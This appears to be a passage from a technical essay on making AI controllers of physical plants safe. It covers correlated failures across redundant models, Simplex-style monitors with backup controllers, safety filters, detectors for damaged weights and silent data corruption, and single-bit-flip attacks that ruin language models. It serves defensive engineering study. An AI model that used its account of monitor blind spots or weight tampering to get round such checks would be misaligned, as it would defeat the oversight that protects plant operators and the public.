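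(1 − β)²(λT)² + β × λT/2.

The first term covers independent failures and the second covers shared ones. With λT at 0.0175, as before, the results are:

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Probability of failure on demand | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 | 29 times |
| 5% | 0.0007 | 12 times |
| 10% | 0.0011 | 8 times |
| 50% | 0.0045 | 2 times |
| 100% | 0.0088 | None |

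If 5% of a channel's failures are shared with the other channels, the probability of failure more than doubles. Adding channels would not help much, because shared failures alone contribute about 0.0004 to that probability however many channels there are. Even a hundred identical channels could not be more than 20 times as reliable as one.

Copies of an AI model share its training, weights and blind spots. Running the dosing model on three computers protects the waterworks from an overheated processor or a flipped memory cell, because such faults usually affect one copy. It doesn't protect against a flood unlike any in the training data, because all three copies receive the same readings and compute the same wrong dose. If half of the controller's dangerous failures came from the model and half from the hardware, β, the share of failures that affect every copy at once, would be about 50%,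 and triplication would only halve the probability of failure. An attacker who alters the weights before the operator installs them can raise β to 100%.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Designers have long tried to avoid shared errors by having separate teams each write a program for the same task, a method called N-version programming. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested it with 27 versions of a missile-defence program written by students at two universities. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance.

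Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They combined different agents, models and programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed an entry test of 200 cases. They then ran each program on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many programs made the same geometrical error, computing the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contained them.

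Voting still helped. Single programs failed on an average of 387 inputs, while groups of three that took a majority vote failed on an average of 131. But one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Without it, the remaining 47 programs averaged 173 failures, so much of the benefit came from outvoting one outlier. The worst group of three failed on 419 inputs. Twenty-seven of the single programs never failed, but a buyer could not have identified them from the entry test.

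Language models show a similar pattern when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. This is a problem for designers, who would naturally choose the most accurate models for a safety-critical vote.

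Newer tests still give reason for concern about shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Some of that gap may come from weaker models in the vote rather than shared errors. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, so the majority often outvoted a correct minority.

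The correlation between forecasting errors shows more directly how much a second opinion helps. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 among models from three companies over 568 questions, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. If three forecasts have errors of equal size and correlation r, averaging them leaves (1 + 2r)/3 of the original error variance. At a correlation of 0.77, averaging cuts the variance by only 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent.

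These figures all come from code, questions and forecasts, so an engineer cannot use them in the beta formula for a dosing model or a vehicle. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes measures for object detection, which is closer to physical control. Until engineers have such measurements for their own plant, they have little reason to assume that models from different suppliers fail independently.

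### Buying back some independence

Defenders of redundancy can reply that the evidence counts against careless diversity, and that designers can choose channels for their differences. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) suggests combining different kinds of model, such as a neural network, a decision tree and a rule-based system, or training each on different data. Some evidence indicates that real differences help. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models by how well a compression program could shrink their answers together, which indicates how much structure the texts share. They also measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated tests, on a scale where 0 means no more than chance. The least diverse pairs scored 0.167 and the most diverse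 0.086, which is 48% lower but still above chance.

Designers therefore have to measure diversity rather than infer it from the suppliers' names, as *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) argues. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes a useful figure, redundancy effectiveness, which is the share of the expected gain from voting that a system achieves. This figure can mislead in safety work, because in the beta table a 5% common-cause share still gives about 95% of the expected gain, yet the system fails more than twice as often as its designers would have promised.

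The sensors have to differ as well as the models. At the water works, a second turbidity meter in the same pipe could clog with the same mud. The pressure drop across the filters is a better check, because it rises as dirt collects in them, even if both meters are stuck. But it responds later than a river sensor, so it may reveal the underdosing only after some dirt has reached the filters.

Diversity also makes voting harder. Three different models will rarely compute the same dose, so a designer has to decide how far apart their answers can be before one counts as faulty. A limit that is too narrow disconnects healthy channels, and one that is too wide lets errors through. The majority may also be wrong. Suppose the storm water needs 60 milligrams per litre, two models trained on calm years compute 31 and 33, and a third, trained on data that include a flood, computes 58. The voter would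 reject the only model that was nearly right. It might be safer for this plant to close the intake when the models disagree widely and the tank is full, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent option.

The owner has to keep paying for all of this. Three different models need three sets of training data, tests and updates, and every extra sensor needs power, wiring and calibration. Technicians also have to test the changeover, including when one channel fails at full load, because a spare that does not take over gives no protection.

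A channel without any AI differs most clearly in design from one that uses it. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing system for cars in which a conventional lidar program, which measures distances with laser pulses, checks for obstacles that the learned software has missed. Engineers can prove that, within stated limits, the lidar program will detect any obstacle tall enough for its distance. However, its caution can slow the car considerably even when the learned software is working properly, and its only response is a full stop. A plant that cannot stop needs a non-AI channel that can also keep it running.

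## The case for replacing the AI with a simpler backup controller

Most waterworks ran for years on rules that an engineer could write on one page, and those rules can take over again if an AI controller is damaged. The AI then loses all control of the equipment, but the town still has water. As with a shutdown system, nobody has to diagnose the damage first. The drawback is that a plant running on simple rules usually uses more chemicals or energy than one run by an undamaged AI.

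The fixed rules in the Darmstadt heating network are a fallback of this kind. A shutdown system would have turned the heating off when the tank's temperature went out of range, and a second copy of the AI might have repeated the original's mistake.

### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha gave this approach its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains it with two programs that sort a list, a slow one that engineers have proved correct and a fast one that is too complex to prove correct. The fast program runs first, inside a wrapper that prevents it from adding, deleting or changing items. A short check then tests whether the list is in order. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or takes too long, the slow one sorts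 the list instead, so the result is correct whatever errors the fast program contains.

In a physical plant, often nobody can tell whether a command is correct before the plant carries it out. Sha proposed the easier check of whether the simple controller could still rescue the plant afterwards. If so, the command goes through, even if it is a poor one. Crenshaw (2008), in a doctoral thesis that Sha supervised, treats this as a general way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

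The architecture has three parts. The AI controller proposes a command in every control cycle. The backup controller computes its own command in the same cycle, so it is always ready to take over. The monitor predicts where the AI's command would take the plant by the next cycle, and operates a switch that decides which command reaches the equipment. Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs (2022), in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation*, write the switching rule in a form equivalent to this:

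- command = u_AI, if the predicted next state lies in R;
- command = u_B, otherwise.

Here u_AI is the AI's command, u_B is the backup's, and R is the set of states from which the backup can keep the plant safe.

Sha says engineers must verify that faults in the AI cannot corrupt the backup or the switch, that the backup runs on time, and that it works despite every fault the designers have agreed to cover. His example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight-control software is complex, while its secondary software is based on Boeing 747 control laws that had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the conditions in which the older laws can keep it stable.

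### The recoverable region

The set R, called the recoverable region, is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Suppose a car is 50 metres from a wall and can brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It can stop in time only if the square of its speed is at most 2 × 4 × 50 = 400, so its speed must not exceed 20 metres per second. At 25 metres per second, the car has not hit anything yet, but it is outside the recoverable region because no controller can stop it before the wall.

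In symbols,

R = {x : φ_B(t; x) ∈ A for all t ≥ 0},

where A is the set of acceptable states and φ_B(t; x) is the state that the plant reaches at time t if it starts at x under the backup's control.

Suppose the plant starts inside R. The monitor passes the AI's command only if it predicts that the next state will also be inside R. Otherwise, the backup takes over from a state inside R and, by definition, keeps the plant there. The plant therefore never leaves R, provided that the monitor's predictions are right.

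This argument uses no facts about the AI, so it covers a corrupted model and a healthy one equally well, which makes it attractive for damaged controllers. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, add that engineers do not have to repeat the proof when they change the AI, and that a more complex AI does not make the proof harder.

Finding R can be difficult, though. For a simple plant, engineers can calculate the whole region in advance. For a complicated one, the monitor can simulate the backup's response from the predicted next state and check that it reaches a state where the plant can safely remain, such as parked for a car or circling in a holding pattern for an aircraft. The simulation needs to cover only the time it takes to reach that state. Longer simulations allow the AI more freedom, because they can show that the backup can recover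 from more distant states, but they are also more sensitive to errors in the model.

### A tank that must not overflow

Suppose a tank overflows at 5 metres, its level can rise at most 0.05 metres a second, and the backup responds to a high level by closing the inlet valve. The gauge reading can be 2 seconds old, so the water may be 0.10 metres higher than the reading. The valve takes 10 seconds to close, during which the water can rise another 0.50 metres. The recoverable region therefore ends at a reading of 4.40 metres. The monitor checks once a second, and the level can rise 0.05 metres between checks, so the switch must act by a reading of 4.35 metres.

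A slower valve leaves less of the tank for the AI to use:

| Time for the valve to close | Total delay | Possible rise | Switch must act by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 13 seconds | 0.65 m | 4.35 m |
| 30 seconds | 33 seconds | 1.65 m | 3.35 m |
| 60 seconds | 63 seconds | 3.15 m | 1.85 m |

If the valve took 97 seconds, the AI would have no working range. The equipment therefore limits what the AI can do as much as the software does, and money may be better spent on a faster valve than on improving the model.

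These figures assume that water enters at the full rate until the valve is completely shut. If the flow fell steadily during the 10 seconds, only half as much water would enter, and the switch could wait until 4.60 metres. That extra working range depends on the designer being right about how the valve closes.

Closing the valve prevents an overflow, but a backup that did nothing else would be a shutdown system. To keep the service going, it also has to refill the tank. It could open the valve when the level falls below 2 metres and close it at 4 metres. An engineer can check by hand that the tank will neither overflow nor run empty under this rule, for any demand within stated limits. The backup would ignore the price of electricity, whereas the AI might have filled the tank at night, when electricity is cheap.

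### Changing the command instead of replacing it

A safety filter keeps the AI in control and changes its commands only as much as safety requires. The designer first defines a function h(x), called a control barrier function, which measures the remaining safety margin. It is positive inside the safe set and zero at the edge. In each cycle, the filter finds the command u that is closest to the AI's command while satisfying the control barrier condition:

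∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

The term f(x) describes how the plant moves by itself, and g(x)u describes the effect of the command. Together with the gradient ∇h(x), they give the margin's rate of change. The function α increases with the margin and is zero when the margin is zero. The condition allows the margin to shrink, but only more slowly as less of it remains, and not at all once it is gone.

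For the tank, h could be 5 minus the level, and α(h) could be 0.1 × h per second. The level may then rise by at most one-tenth of the remaining margin each second. Below 4.5 metres this does not restrict the AI, because the level can never rise faster than 0.05 metres a second. At 4.8 metres the limit is 0.02 metres a second, so the filter would reduce a command of 0.05 to 0.02 and leave a command of 0.01 unchanged. This version assumes that the inflow responds at once, so with a slow valve the designer would have to include the valve's position in the model.

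Engineers disagree about whether switching or filtering is smoother. Hobbs and colleagues write that switching can make a controller chatter (jump rapidly between commands), which wears out the equipment, and that filters avoid this. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) report in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that filters can also chatter near the edge of the safe set, when small fluctuations repeatedly turn the constraint on and off. They add that a filter must solve an optimisation problem every cycle, and that for some plants it may not find an answer in time.

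A filter is less disruptive than a backup controller when a working AI occasionally issues commands that are too aggressive. It suits a damaged AI less well, because the AI still chooses every command within the limits. A corrupted model could keep the tank almost full all day, or swing the flow up and down for hours, without breaking the barrier condition. A designer could combine the two methods by letting the filter correct occasional commands and switching to the backup if corrections become frequent.

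### Aircraft and data centres

In autumn 2014, the US Air Force put a system of this type, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on its F-16 fighters. It treats the pilot as the controller that nobody can verify. In May 2016, a student pilot fainted in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground, as Hobbs and colleagues recount.

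Auto GCAS constantly predicts the path of its own recovery manoeuvre and begins the manoeuvre when that path comes too close to the terrain. To set this threshold, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers concluded that pilots would accept an automatic recovery if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. This order makes sense because pilots can turn the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off, which would leave them with no protection. Some industrial operators likewise disable a shutdown system after too many spurious trips.

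The US military began adding Auto GCAS to the F-35 in 2019. Engineers have developed a version that avoids other aircraft as well as the ground. ASTM has published a standard for similar architectures in unmanned aircraft, and a later edition allows filters as well as switches.

In 2018, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind announced that an AI was directly controlling the cooling of several Google data centres. Every five minutes, the AI read thousands of sensors and chose the settings that it predicted would use the least energy within the operators' safety limits. The local control system then checked those settings again before applying them. If the AI broke a limit or an operator turned it off, control passed gradually to the ordinary cooling rules to avoid sudden changes. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%.

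In 2022, Luo and colleagues described trials of a learned cooling controller at two other facilities, where it saved about 9% and 13%. Learned control has since spread to heavier industry, including the gas plant at Fadhili. Owners want the AI because of these savings, but the savings are not evidence that the fallback works.

### Tests with faults and a simulated attack

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested the fallback on two machines. In both, a hypervisor, a small program that divides up a computer's hardware, kept the neural network in one compartment and the monitor and backup in another.

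The first machine balanced a pendulum upright on a rotating arm. The monitor combined the angles and speeds into one number, which was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to a conventional controller, which restored the balance.

A complete exchange with the neural network took up to 3.98 milliseconds of a 4-millisecond cycle. Partly to save time, Nesti and colleagues checked only the pendulum's current state and did not predict the next one, so a single bad command could have put the pendulum in a state from which the backup controller could not recover it. This never happened in their tests, probably because their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious.

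The second machine was a rover that drove along a corridor. As the rover approached a wall, its backup reduced the speed limit in two stages, then stopped the rover. When the team threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. The team also doubled the speed the network requested, to imitate an attack. The rover still reached the end of the corridor without a collision, because the backup limited its speed near the walls.

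Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying one number is much milder than a real intrusion. An attacker who controlled the network's compartment could send any command, but the monitor would check those commands in the same way. The greater danger is an attack that reaches the safety system, as Triton did. In the rover, the safety system is the monitor, so the designers gave its compartment no internet connection.

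### What the backup depends on

A backup controller can replace damaged software, but it still needs working sensors and equipment. If the tank's gauge sticks at 3 metres, the monitor will never switch to the backup, and if the valve jams open, switching will not help. Auto GCAS leaves the pilot unprotected when a subsystem it relies on has failed. It will not start a recovery, which is a sensible precaution because a pull-up based on a false attitude reading could fly the aircraft into the ground.

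Designers can reduce this dependence by giving the backup its own instruments. On the rover, the backup used only a lidar, while the network could also use a camera. At the water works, a float switch near the top of the tank would still work if the main gauge stuck. Physical damage is harder to handle, because a leaking pipe or a weak pump changes the plant. A recoverable region calculated for undamaged equipment may then include states from which the backup can no longer recover.

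The model can also be wrong when nothing is damaged. If the tank's owner adds a second pump and the level can now rise by 0.08 metres a second, it can rise by 1.04 metres during the 13-second delay, so the switch at 4.35 metres would come too late.

Jäger and colleagues measured how much such errors matter, using a wheeled robot that had to stay within 1 metre of a path. They prepared a slower and a faster version of a conventional steering controller as backups and calculated a recoverable region for each. Then they reversed the main controller's steering and varied how far ahead the monitor predicted.

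| Test | Prediction | Largest distance from the path |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 simulated runs with the same equations as the proof | 0.05 seconds | 0.98 m |
| Simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise | 0.05 seconds | 3.3 m |
| Real robot | 0.05 seconds | 11.4 m |
| Real robot | 0.5 seconds | 1.1 m |
| Real robot | 0.75 seconds | 0.7 m |

The proof held for the equations but failed badly on the real robot, because the equations left out effects such as wheel slip. Predicting further ahead made the monitor switch earlier, which gave the backup more room. With a prediction of 0.75 seconds, the robot stayed within the limit in all 70 interventions, though this is still compatible with a failure rate of about 4%. The longer prediction was a correction found by experiment and was not part of the original proof. Jäger and colleagues want to include wheel slip and slow motors in the calculation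 so that they no longer have to tune the prediction by trial.

Engineers at a waterworks should therefore test the switch on the real plant, for example by timing the valve under full pressure. They should repeat the test as the valve ages.

### When the backup is too cautious

A backup that takes over too often loses the benefits of the AI and may itself disrupt the service. Bansal and colleagues measured this in a driving simulator, where they made the AI miss a parked obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the AI alone hit it in all ten runs, while a lidar-based backup stopped the car every time. When the obstacle was in the next lane and posed no danger, the backup still braked, and the car finished only one run in ten.

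They then gave the backup the AI's estimate of where the lanes were, which let it respond to an obstacle in the next lane by easing off the accelerator. The car finished seven runs in ten, still without a collision. In a separate simulation, the safety program reported the missed obstacle to the AI's planner instead of braking immediately. The planner steered around it and finished 29 of 39 runs.

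This improvement makes the backup depend on the controller it is supposed to replace. Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee still holds if lane detection is independent of obstacle detection and only obstacle detection fails. They also show that if both fail, the car is at greater risk than with the cautious backup. In their experiment, the same neural network supplied both outputs, so corrupted weights could plausibly affect both. Sharing information is therefore better suited to an AI that occasionally misses something than to one that someone has tampered with.

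Another remedy is to prepare several backups and choose among them according to the situation. In matched simulations by Jäger and colleagues, the monitor let the main controller drift an average of 0.44 metres from the path before intervening when it had both a slower and a faster backup, compared with 0.41 metres with only the slower one and 0.39 metres with only the faster one. This gain was modest, and the pair was less reliable on the real robot when the monitor predicted half a second ahead. Each backup alone kept the robot within 1 metre in every intervention, out of a combined total of 86. The pair failed in 3 of 43 interventions, when the monitor switched to the faster backup during a recovery. Extending the prediction to 0.75 seconds eliminated these failures.

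Several backups can also conflict with one another. An aircraft that is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace may be able to avoid only one of the two. Hobbs and colleagues describe one design that deals with the most critical danger first, and another that looks for one manoeuvre that avoids both. The second gives better results but costs more to develop, and both make the switch more complicated. The argument for Simplex rests on parts that engineers can verify, so each additional backup should bring a clear benefit.

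### Giving control back to the AI

Returning control to the AI too early can start a cycle in which the AI drives the plant to the limit and the backup brings it back within safe bounds. Suppose the damaged AI always fills the tank at full speed, and the town's water use lowers the level by 0.01 metres a second while the valve is closed. After each switch to the backup, the level reaches about 5 metres before it falls. If the AI gets control back at 4.35 metres, the cycle takes about 78 seconds and repeats some 1,100 times a day. If it gets control back at 3.35 metres, the cycle takes about 200 seconds and repeats about 440 times a day.

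Engineers call this gap between the two thresholds hysteresis. Nesti and colleagues used a wide gap for their pendulum. The backup took over at 1 on the instability scale and returned control only below 0.1. A gap prevents rapid switching when a healthy AI comes near the limit. It can't repair a damaged AI, though, and 440 valve movements a day would still wear out the valve.

Alternating between two controllers can also make a plant unstable, even if each one keeps it stable by itself. One may leave the plant moving in a way that the other amplifies. Engineers can prevent this by running each controller for a minimum time so that disturbances die down, or by finding one measure of the plant's distance from its target that shrinks under both controllers. The first method is easier to apply to an AI, because the second requires a proof about how the AI behaves.

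The incoming controller also has to start from the plant's current settings. If a valve is half open but the AI's last command before the backup took over was to open it fully, repeating that command would suddenly increase the flow. The AI should therefore keep receiving measurements while the backup is in charge, and its first commands should change the settings gradually.

The tank may be at a safe 3 metres only because the backup put it there, so a normal plant state doesn't show that the AI is working properly. Automatic return to the AI is reasonable after an outside disturbance, such as the push on the pendulum. The switch should be latched when damage is suspected, as it was on the rover, where an operator had to acknowledge each safety stop before the network could drive again. A plant could combine the two by allowing one automatic return and latching the backup if a second switch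 follows within a day.

### Tasks without a simple controller

Some tasks are too difficult for any simple program. A one-page rule cannot control a car in heavy traffic or a walking robot for long. The backup may then have to perform a reduced version of the task, such as pulling over or standing still, and the system provides less service.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a way to use a complex backup without verifying it first. The backup proposes a complete plan that ends in a known safe state, and the monitor checks that plan by simulation. If the backup later fails to produce a plan that passes, the plant follows the last one that did. Engineers then have to trust the monitor and its model, but not the backup. This works for an aircraft that can always fly to a holding circle, but less well if conditions change so quickly that the stored plan becomes unsafe.

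*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping large general-purpose models out of direct control. The models would help interpret the surroundings and suggest plans, and a Simplex layer with a verified controller would stand between the learned controller and the machine. This is a research agenda, not a tested design, but it would at least give the backup a narrower task than the model.

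The coagulant dose at the water works is difficult for a different reason. A backup is easy to write, for example a fixed high dose whenever the river is brown, but the recoverable region is much harder to define. Underdosed water can take an hour to pass the filters, so by the time an instrument detects the dirt, an hour's worth of badly treated water is already on its way. The monitor would have to assess whether the dose itself is right, which requires the same knowledge of water chemistry that the owner bought the AI for. It also measures only the plant, so it would need another way to detect damage that has not yet changed the water. Simplex therefore protects the tank level much better than the dose, which would still need the shutdown relay on the intake.

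## Can a damaged controller tell that it is damaged?

At the water works, underdosed water can take an hour to pass the filters, so a monitor that measures only the plant raises the alarm late. An earlier warning has to come from the controller or from something that checks it. But if the controller's weights are corrupted, it would use those same weights to judge its own condition. On present evidence, a controller can give some useful warnings of its own damage, but nobody should rely on its report that it is undamaged.

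All five responses need a trigger. The state of the plant triggers the shutdown relay and the Simplex monitor, but it may change too late. Task shedding, handover and the switch to a spare computer start only once the damage is detected, and shedding the right tasks also requires knowing which ability the controller has lost.

### What each detector catches

| Detector | How it works | Catches | Misses |
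|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat timer | Raises an alarm when a regular signal stops | A crash or a lost connection | Wrong commands sent on time |
| Checksum on weights | Compares a number computed from the stored weights with a reference | Weights that have changed since someone made the reference | Faulty processors, false readings, drift |
| Known-answer test | Gives the model an input whose correct output is on file | Lasting faults that affect the test input | Intermittent faults, errors on other inputs |
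| Plausibility check | Compares readings and commands with physical limits and with each other | Impossible or contradictory values | Wrong values that are physically possible |
| Disagreement between models | Compares several answers to the same input | A fault in one copy | Errors that the models share |
| Unfamiliar-input detector | Measures how far an input lies from the training data | A flood beyond the training data | Corrupted weights, a sensor stuck at an ordinary value |

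Heartbeats are an uncertain way to detect even a crash. In *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors*, Duarte, Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) explain that a failed program looks the same as a slow one when messages can take any length of time. They advise suspecting a failure only after more than one timeout.

Checks for impossible numbers catch few of the errors that a faulty chip makes. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults in the circuits of a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), the usual hardware for large AI models. About 28,000 runs froze or produced a hardware error, which a timer or the chip itself could report, but another 25,000 finished with wrong results and gave no warning. Only 1% of the corrupted values were infinite or "not a number", the two results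 that software most easily recognises as errors. About half were zero, and the rest looked like ordinary numbers. A dose of zero would be obvious at the water works, but a zero partway through the calculation could still lead to a believable dose.

The stuck turbidity sensor shows why detectors have to complement one another. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) includes detection of unfamiliar inputs and monitoring for drift in its guidelines for AI systems. An unfamiliar-input detector would probably have flagged the true storm reading, but the frozen reading looks like one from a calm day. A plausibility check could catch it, because real readings fluctuate slightly and this one stays the same to the last digit.

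A checksum can also test a calculation while it runs. Suppose a layer of the model multiplies the input rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the weights 5 and 6. The results are 17 and 39, which add up to 56. Adding the rows first gives (4, 6), and multiplying that by the weights also gives 56. If a processor fault turns 39 into 37, the totals no longer match. But if the second weight had already changed from 6 to 7, both totals would be 62 and the check would pass. The owner therefore needs a separate checksum on the stored weights.

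Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, applied such checks to about 31% of the matrix calculations in three language models and prevented 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss from injected faults. They also had a model produce the first word of its answer twice and compared the two. The comparison caught 82% of the faults that reduced accuracy, and it delayed the first word by only 3.4%. Most of the faults it missed had corrupted the stored context that both attempts used.

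### Processors that give wrong results without warning

Some defective processors keep running and return wrong results, which engineers call silent data corruption. Software engineers usually assume that a defective processor will crash instead. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates from Google's data centres that about 5,000 chips per million are defective despite passing the manufacturers' tests, at least ten times the industry's target, and that about 1,000 per million corrupt data silently. At that rate, about three in a fleet of 3,000 cars with one chip each would sometimes compute wrongly, though chips made for cars may have a different rate.

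Known-answer tests find only some of these chips. On one of Google's server platforms, a few days of testing before deployment caught 12% of the defective machines. Later tests caught 29%, another 49% were identified through suspicious events such as crashes, and checks inside important software caught the remaining 10%. Many faults appear only at certain voltages or temperatures. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) traces lasting and intermittent faults to hidden manufacturing defects, ageing circuits and aggressive power settings, and notes that some chips produce errors only under heavy load. A test on an idle machine could miss these errors.

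Google's figures also show that short daily tests might take years to find a fault. The median defective AI chip produced 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 1,090 hours. Mitra and colleagues reasonably call this frequent, since errors from radiation are far rarer. But an operator who tested one such chip for ten minutes a day would need about 18 years to reach 1,090 hours. Checks on the controller's real calculations cover far more hours, and they run under the conditions in which the faults occur.

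Corruption can also damage a model before its owner receives it. According to *TrainSDC* (2026), Google's Gemini team estimated that silent corruption could affect training every one to two weeks. Some of these errors fade as training continues, while others do lasting harm. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) cites a ByteDance warning that one corrupted gradient, the correction that training applies to the weights, can spread to every machine in the run. A checksum made after such a run would match the damaged weights, so it would not reveal the damage. A small dosing model, trained for a few hours on one machine, is much less exposed.

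### How few altered bits can ruin a model

Neural networks tolerate most small errors but fail badly on a few. When Huang and colleagues flipped one random bit at a time, average accuracy fell by at most about 5 percentage points on any of 13 tasks. The damage depended heavily on which bit flipped. In the 16-bit number format they used, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into 32,768. Flips in that position cut one model's accuracy on a set of reading questions from 84% to 63%, while flips in any other position left it at 80% or more.

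Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, found the same pattern in a small language model. In 500 trials, they randomly flipped about 3 in every 10,000 weight bits. Most trials did little harm, but 26 ruined the model, and they traced some of those failures to a single bit. They then rearranged the calculation to spread the influence of the most sensitive values, and saw no such failure in 1,000 random trials on the models they tested.

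An attacker can choose which bits to alter. Earlier attacks on neural networks had to alter tens of bits to reduce accuracy to guesswork. *SBFA* (2025) reports that one altered bit pushed Qwen, Llama and Gemma language models below the level of random guessing on standard tests. The altered weight stayed within the normal range for its layer, so a range check would miss the change, but a sound checksum would catch it. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, November 2026) reports that the effect varies with the bit, and that one flip can make a model tend to repeat the same output whatever the input. In a controller, a repeated command could look normal when conditions are steady.

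These experiments used language models, so their failure rates do not apply to a small dosing network. But the experiments show that a model with billions of weights does not necessarily degrade gradually when a few weights are wrong.

### Controllers that test one another

If a controller cannot reliably test itself, several could test each other. In *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966) assumed that a healthy unit always correctly judges the unit it tests, while a faulty one may return any verdict. They proved that identifying every faulty unit from the test results, when up to t units may be faulty, requires at least 2t + 1 units in total.

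A system of 2t units is too small because its test results can be ambiguous. Suppose the units form two equal groups, and every unit passes the members of its own group and fails the members of the other. These results could occur with either group faulty and the other healthy, so they don't identify the faulty group. When t = 1, the system is two controllers that each report the other as faulty.

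If at most t units are faulty, 2t + 1 units are enough to identify the faulty ones, provided that the units test one another thoroughly. In a loop where each unit passes the next, the units are either all healthy or all faulty. A loop of more than t units can't be all faulty, so its units are all healthy and their test results for the remaining units are correct. When every unit tests every other, such a loop always exists, because at least t + 1 units are healthy.

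To identify up to t faulty units, each unit also needs at least t others to test it. Five controllers are enough to identify two faulty ones if at least two others test each controller, but not if they stand in a ring and each tests only its neighbour. A lone controller allows only t = 0, so its own test results are not guaranteed to identify even one fault.

The number is lower than the 3f + 1 that Byzantine agreement requires, because here a trusted outsider collects all the results. For AI, the assumption that a healthy unit always judges correctly is less likely to hold than the assumption of a trusted outsider, because undamaged copies of one model share its blind spots.

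### When most alarms are false

Even a detector that seems accurate can be useless if it runs often and real faults are rare. Suppose a detector runs once a minute and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of its checks. Its 1,440 checks a day would produce about 1.4 false alarms a day, or 526 a year. If the controller suffers one real fault a year and the detector catches it, only one alarm in 527 is genuine. If every alarm stopped the plant for an hour, false alarms would shut it down for 22 days a year.

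The usual remedy for false alarms is to act only after several alarms in a row. The table compares detectors that detect a real fault in 90% and 50% of checks, on the assumption that false alarms are independent.

| Alarms in a row needed | False triggers a year | Average delay, 90% detector | Average delay, 50% detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 526 | 1.1 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.3 minutes | 6 minutes |
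| 3 | 0.0005 | 3.7 minutes | 14 minutes |

A waterworks can easily wait four minutes, but an electricity grid may have only seconds. Its detector would have to check much more often, which gives it more chances to raise a false alarm.

False alarms often have a lasting cause, such as a dirty sensor or unusual but harmless river water. Suppose that after one false alarm, the next check has a 90% chance of giving another. The same 526 false alarms then come in about 53 episodes a year, averaging ten minutes each. Requiring three alarms in a row still leaves 43 false triggers a year, and requiring ten in a row leaves 20. The extra alarms add delay but little certainty, because they have the same cause as the first.

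A second alarm is more informative if it comes from a different kind of evidence. Google applies this idea to crashes in the operating system's kernel. Mitra and colleagues give an example of a rule that flags a processor core when it accounts for at least 80% of a machine's crashes, with five or more crashes in 30 days, in at least three different parts of the code. The last condition excludes a software bug that keeps crashing the same function. More than 70% of the flagged cores were silently corrupting data, and fewer than 10% were false alarms. The water works could similarly require both a turbidity alarm and an unusual rise in filter pressure, but it would need a window shorter than 30 days.

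### Attackers can hide damage or fake it

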